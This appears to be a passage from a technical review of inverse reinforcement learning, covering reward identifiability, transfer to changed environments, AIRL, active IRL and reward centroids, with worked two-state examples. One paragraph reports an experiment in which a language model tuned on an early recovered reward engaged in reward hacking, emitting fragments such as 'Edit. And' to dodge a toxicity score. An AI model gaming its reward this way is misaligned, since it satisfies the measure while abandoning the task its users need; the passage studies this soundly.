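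Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, report a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards. They start with a broad prior on the weights and update it on pairs of responses in five rounds. On a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, the resulting reward ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly. Its probabilities were off by an average of 4 percentage points for pairs and 9 for single texts. We would expect this difference if the prompt's constant is hard to determine, because the responses in a pair share a prompt.

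The distribution narrowed sharply over the rounds, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. But it narrowed far more over five rounds than in a single-round run, although accuracy was about the same. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation rather than the data. The distribution also covers only linear rewards that ignore the prompt and have a fixed scale, so its width doesn't reflect uncertainty about those assumptions.

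Bou and colleagues propose using the variance of a text's reward as a warning that the text is unlike the training data. The variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a standard measure of distance from those data. Much of this correlation follows from the definition, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted squared distance from the centre of the features. The variance can still be useful. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in prompts, it identified the affected responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a toxicity classifier was close to chance.

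Their retraining test is the most informative part. Tuning the original model on the reward from the last round reduced toxicity about as much as tuning it on the true reward. Tuning it on the reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" that no longer answered the prompt. Neither model in the training pairs normally wrote such fragments, so the data hardly constrained the reward for them, as in the Mirage problem.

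Bou and colleagues hope auditors will use the method to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve". Their experiments support the narrower claim that, when the objective is a known classifier, the method can recover a ranking good enough to train on.

### Checks to run

1. Compute the soft-optimal policy for the recovered reward and compare its likelihood on held-out transitions with that of a well-regularised clone. A clear shortfall means that the reward doesn't explain the log.
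2. Repeat the procedure with other random seeds and compare the results under one normalisation.
3. Report a sign or a comparison between states only if it holds under every credible normalisation.
4. Count how often the log contains the states and actions behind each statement, including the next states.
5. Simulate an expert with a known reward, give it a log of the same size, and see how closely the method recovers the raw numbers. Then repeat the test with a slightly wrong anchor and discount factor.
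6. If a simulator is available, train a new policy on the reward from scratch and look at where it goes, especially if it visits states that the expert never did.

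## Using a recovered reward when the environment changes

All the rewards that fit the expert's demonstrations rank plans in the same order in the environment that produced the log. If an action later leads to a different state, those rewards can give opposite predictions. A recovered reward should also be more useful than a clone after such a change, because the clone only captures what the expert did under the old transitions.

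### Why log π transfers nothing beyond the clone

The reward log π(a|s) makes the cloned policy π soft-optimal, because a soft value of zero in every state solves the soft Bellman equation. This solution does not depend on the transitions or the discount factor, so it still holds when they change. It is also the only bounded solution, so a researcher who solves the new environment under this reward gets π again.

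Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π an "entangled" reward because its value for each action depends on what the expert did in the old environment.

### One changed destination

Suppose that moving from B now leaves the two-state expert in B, and everything else stays the same. Any reward that fits the old log has the form log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E_old[V(s')], where V is the soft value it implies in the old environment. Subtracting V(s) − γ E_new[V(s')] doesn't affect the policy in the new environment, because that is a shaping term there. This leaves

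log π(a|s) + γ (E_new[V(s')] − E_old[V(s')])

So the prediction from the recovered reward starts with the cloned policy and adds a correction for each action whose destination has changed. The correction depends on the old soft values, which cloning does not determine. In the example, only moving from B has a new destination, and its correction is 0.9 [V(B) − V(A)].

| Reward | Old V(B) − V(A) | Predicted chance of moving from A | Predicted chance of moving from B |
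|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting earns zero | 4.70 | 96% | 98.6% |
| log π | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| IQ-Learn with a very weak penalty | −0.44 | 11% | 40% |
| Waiting earns zero in A and −0.5 in B | −0.30 | 14% | 43% |

All four rewards reproduce the old log exactly. Under the first reward, the expert can now collect 4.23 at every step in B. This outweighs what it loses by moving there, so the predicted chance of leaving A rises from 20 to 96 per cent.

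That prediction is right only if waiting earns nothing in both states. If waiting in B incurs the parking fee of 0.5 from the earlier example, the last row is right instead. A researcher who overlooked the fee would predict that the expert moves from B 98.6 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 43 per cent.

IQ-Learn's reward carries information about the old environment but not the new one, because Garg and colleagues compute it from the training transitions. The expert's preferences give no reason for the gap between V(B) and V(A) to be −0.44.

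Transferring such a reward requires computing it with the old transitions, holding it fixed, and solving the new environment from scratch. Keeping the old Q-function and recomputing Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] with the new transitions would produce a reward for which that Q-function solves the new soft Bellman equation by construction, so the predictions would go back to 20 and 50 per cent.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

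An expert's reward may depend only on its state. Suppose a different two-state expert receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, whatever action it takes. In the original environment, it heads for A 71 per cent of the time from either state. If we know that the reward depends only on the state, we can infer from these choices that it is exactly 1 higher in A than in B.

The recovered reward can still be used to predict the expert's behaviour when the environment changes. If moving from B now leads back to B, the expert can't leave B after entering it. The reward then implies that the expert's chance of leaving A falls from 29 to 4 per cent, whereas the behavioural clone would still leave A 29 per cent of the time.

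Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Fu and colleagues, builds this restriction into a classifier that learns to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. The classifier's estimate that a transition came from the expert is

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)), with f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. Training repeats three steps:

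1. Run the learner's policy in the environment and record the transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D separates the expert's transitions from the learner's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. This equals f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s), so the policy is maximising f plus its own entropy.

At an exact optimum, the learner matches the expert, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, and f equals the log of the expert's policy. Kang points out that behavioural cloning already provides this log-policy. The gain over cloning therefore has to come from splitting f into g and h.

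Kang proves that the split is unique under certain conditions. Write g = r + δ and h = V + Δ, where r and V are the true reward and soft value. With deterministic transitions, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so at the optimum

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γ Δ(s') = 0

for every possible transition. If two states can both follow the same state s, then Δ must be equal at both. If a chain of such pairs connects all the states, Δ is a constant c everywhere, and so δ = (1 − γ)c. The recovered g is then the true reward plus a constant.

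Each condition in this proof is necessary:

- *The reward depends only on the state.* If g can also depend on the action, any choice of h has a matching g, and the whole set of shaped rewards returns.
- *Transitions are deterministic.* When they are random, h(s') varies with the outcome but the expert's log-probability doesn't, so f may be unable to match it on every transition.
- *The states are connected.* Suppose that an environment alternates strictly between day and night states. A day state and a night state can never follow the same state, so a bonus for daylight is undetectable. Its size would matter in a new environment that let the agent stay in daylight.
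- *Training reaches the exact optimum.* Otherwise f partly reflects how the learner still differs from the expert.

Random transitions can also hide part of a reward that depends only on the state. Suppose there are three states, X, Y and Z, and in every state one action leads to Y while the other leads to X or Z with equal probability. Adding −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1 to the rewards of X, Y and Z doesn't change the expert's behaviour, because both actions bring an expected extra reward of 0.1 at the next step. In an environment where the expert could choose between X and Z, the same change would matter a great deal, because it raises Z's reward by 2 relative to X's.

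One of Fu and colleagues' transfer theorems doesn't require deterministic transitions, and this example satisfies the theorem's conditions but contradicts its conclusion. Kang describes the missing condition, which is that a function of the state can have the same expected next value under every action only if it is constant. Kang also discusses a 2024 method by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with an average from a learned transition model. This lets f match the expert's log-probabilities, but it doesn't supply the missing condition.

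No reward that depends only on the state is consistent with the original two-state expert's choices, so the classifier could never reach its optimum on that expert.

In their simplest experiment, Fu and colleagues generated random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered that reward, which led to optimal behaviour under new transitions. When g could also depend on the action, a policy trained on the recovered reward in the new environment did only slightly better than random. These transitions were random, so determinism isn't always needed in practice. Randomly drawn transitions are unlikely to produce a coincidence like the one with X, Y and Z.

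Larger changes were also tested, including a maze where the opening moved from one side of a wall to the other. Only agents trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on rewards that could depend on the action took the old, blocked path. Another test used a reward learned from a simulated four-legged robot to train the same robot after two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl with its other two legs and scored 130. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59, and training on the true reward gave 316.

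The restriction lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On an intact simulated cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one. A reward that accounts for effort can't depend on the state alone, so the restriction may be wrong for tasks of this kind.

The training procedure also needs the environment, because its first step runs the learner's policy. If a researcher has only a fixed set of demonstrations and the transitions are deterministic, they could instead use regression to fit g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) to the cloned policy's log-probabilities. A poor fit would be evidence that the reward doesn't depend on the state alone.

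### How different the training environments must be

Demonstrations from a second environment can replace the restriction on the reward, and in principle a rank test can show whether the two environments differ enough for this. But the test assumes that we know both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with finite data a pair of environments can pass the test and still give a useless reward.

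Their counterexample has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first training environment, every action leads to the bad state with probability 3/4. In the second, every action leads there with probability 1/4, except that one action has a slightly higher probability when taken in the bad state. The two environments pass the rank test however small that increase is.

But the actions hardly matter in either environment, so both experts choose almost at random, and a reward with its sign reversed fits their choices almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, it would stay 66 per cent of the time under the true reward and 36 per cent under the reversed one.

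Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. An environment's shaping terms form a flat surface in the space of rewards, and demonstrations from that environment can't distinguish rewards that differ only by a shaping term. Principal angles measure the tilt between two environments' surfaces. The smallest angle is always zero because neither expert's demonstrations can reveal a constant added to every reward, so the useful measure is the second-smallest angle, θ.

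Suppose that both experts come within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. A policy trained on that reward, under any transitions at all, then falls short of the best possible by at most

ε̂ / (K sin²(θ/2))

where K depends on the problem and the shortfall counts entropy as well as reward. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. In the two-state problem, changing where one move leads tilts the surface by 32 degrees. Demonstrations from both versions would therefore determine the reward, with the tilt multiplying the error by about 13.

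The constant K can be extremely small. For entropy with a temperature of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound contains a factor of exp(2/(1 − γ)), which is about 485 million when γ = 0.9. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst-case guarantee and leave open how much the constants can be improved.

There is also a proven guarantee for a single expert, but only for similar environments. Part of the error it allows grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce that part.

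Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran experiments on a grid with wind. One expert faced wind blowing north, and the other faced equally strong wind blowing east. They varied the wind strength and the number of demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, and improved the policies trained on the recovered reward, both in a south wind and in still air with the actions rearranged.

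Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. After each demonstration, their algorithm estimates how much more it could learn about the reward from each available environment and picks the most informative one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature is known.

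The error bound for a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be identified from any of the training environments, so collecting more data from those environments does not reduce it.

Villin and colleagues tested the methods on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, from either one environment or a set of ten. In one kind of set, the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the other some were much more unusual than the rest. They then measured each method's worst result over 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

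| Method | Environments available for training | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Robust imitation (one policy for all environments) | Ten | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, each environment in turn | Ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, active choice | Ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |

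With one training environment, the recovered reward transferred worse than the behavioural clone. This is strong evidence against the idea that inverse reinforcement learning generalises better just because it recovers a reward. Robust imitation, which learns no reward to re-optimise, also achieved most of the available improvement in the set of evenly different environments. Much of the benefit there came from training on demonstrations from several environments.

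Some of the most informative environments were ones the expert couldn't solve. In a set of 100 mazes, the active method often chose layouts in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other. The active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100.

A researcher who can't collect new demonstrations could still use these results to choose between existing logs. For example, they may learn more about drivers' preferences from records of one unusual city than from records of several similar cities.

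### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Even with a correct anchor, estimation errors in the reward carry over into the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with two fixed logs, neither of which contains rewards. The source log contains the expert's decisions in the old environment. The target log contains transitions from the new environment, which need not come from an expert. The transitions, discount factor and temperature can differ between the two environments.

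The obvious procedure has two stages. The first recovers a normalised reward from the source log, and the second solves the new environment with that reward held fixed. Because the fitted source Q-function never satisfies its Bellman equation perfectly, the remaining error becomes part of the reward used in the second stage.

The source Bellman error can also be used to correct this. In the two-state example, waiting in B forever is worth −6.93 under log π. Suppose the fit gives −6.50. The Bellman error is then −0.69 + 0.9 × (−6.50) + 6.50 = −0.04. This error is small, but it recurs at every future step, and its discounted sum is −0.43. Adding that sum to the estimate gives the correct value of −6.93.

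Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together as a single minimax problem. One set of functions represents the Q-values for both environments, and another detects where those values violate the Bellman equations. Near the solution, solving the equations jointly applies the correction automatically, so a small source Bellman error has no first-order effect on the target values. With unlimited data, the joint and two-stage methods give the same answer.

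The joint method can't correct errors in the estimated transitions, and both methods take the normalisation as given. The joint method also needs the source log to cover the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit in the new environment. When the coverage and modelling assumptions hold, the proven bound on the root-mean-square error of the target Q-values shrinks like n^(−1/4) for both methods, where n is the size of each log. Another bound limits the reward lost because of this error, and it is looser for long horizons and low temperatures.

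Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They changed how patients responded to treatment in the new environment and used "no treatment" as the anchor. The target log had 25,000 episodes. The results below are for 2,500 source episodes and a target temperature of 0.05.

| | Two stages | Joint |
|---|---|---|
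| Mean squared error of state values in the new environment | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Mean squared error of the recovered reward | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Regret of the new policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The joint method estimated patients' prospects (the state values) far more accurately, but its treatment decisions were only about 2 per cent better. It is therefore most useful when someone needs the values themselves, for example to decide whether a treatment policy is good enough to adopt. A variant that started from the two-stage solution and learned a correction had a reward error of 18.6 but estimated the state values about as well as the joint method. So a method's reward accuracy in the old environment can be a poor guide to how well it will do in the new one.

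### Averaging over the rewards that fit

When the researcher has no credible anchor, no second environment, and no reason to think that the reward depends only on the state, most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, with no assurance that it is the right one. A more cautious approach picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall across those rewards is smallest, but this can be too conservative and is hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes minimising the average shortfall instead.

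A plan's shortfall under a given reward is the best attainable value minus the plan's own value. The best attainable value does not depend on which plan we choose, so we minimise the average shortfall over many rewards by maximising the plan's average value. A plan's value is linear in the reward, so this average equals the plan's value under the average reward, or centroid. We can therefore minimise the average shortfall by planning with the centroid.

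The average depends on how we weight the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 still makes some expert policies more probable than others before we see any data. They instead limit the soft values and soft advantages, which removes this bias in the environment where the expert acted.

For a softmax expert with policy π, every reward that fits the demonstrations is log π plus a shaping term. If each soft value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −C and C, the shaping terms average to zero, so the centroid of these rewards is log π. This is also the clone's own reward, and soft planning with it returns the clone.

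Lazzati and Metelli plan without entropy, so their policy can respond to new transitions. In the changed two-state environment, it would stay in A forever. If the true reward for waiting were zero, staying in A would be worth zero, while going to B and repeatedly choosing "move" there would be worth 32.45. Staying in A is the best plan on average over the assumed range of rewards, but not necessarily a good one for this expert.

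The centroid is also provably practical to estimate from a log. The number of trajectories required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, and is larger when the expert rarely visits some states or rarely takes some actions.

The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid and assumed full knowledge of the expert's policy in the states the expert visited. In the new environment, the arrow actions worked in reverse, so choosing "right" moved the agent left. Under the centroid policy, the agent tried to repeat the expert's recorded actions in the same states. This makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to reach a particular square. The simulations compare the policy with the expert's behaviour rather than scoring it against a true reward, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

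A range of predictions may be more useful than an average. In the changed two-state environment, the log-odds of moving rather than waiting in B are 0.9 [V(B) − V(A)], where V(A) and V(B) are the soft values from the old environment. If outside evidence shows only that these values differ by at most 1, the probability of moving is between 29 and 71 per cent. If we also know that V(B) is at least as high as V(A), the probability is between 50 and 71 per cent.
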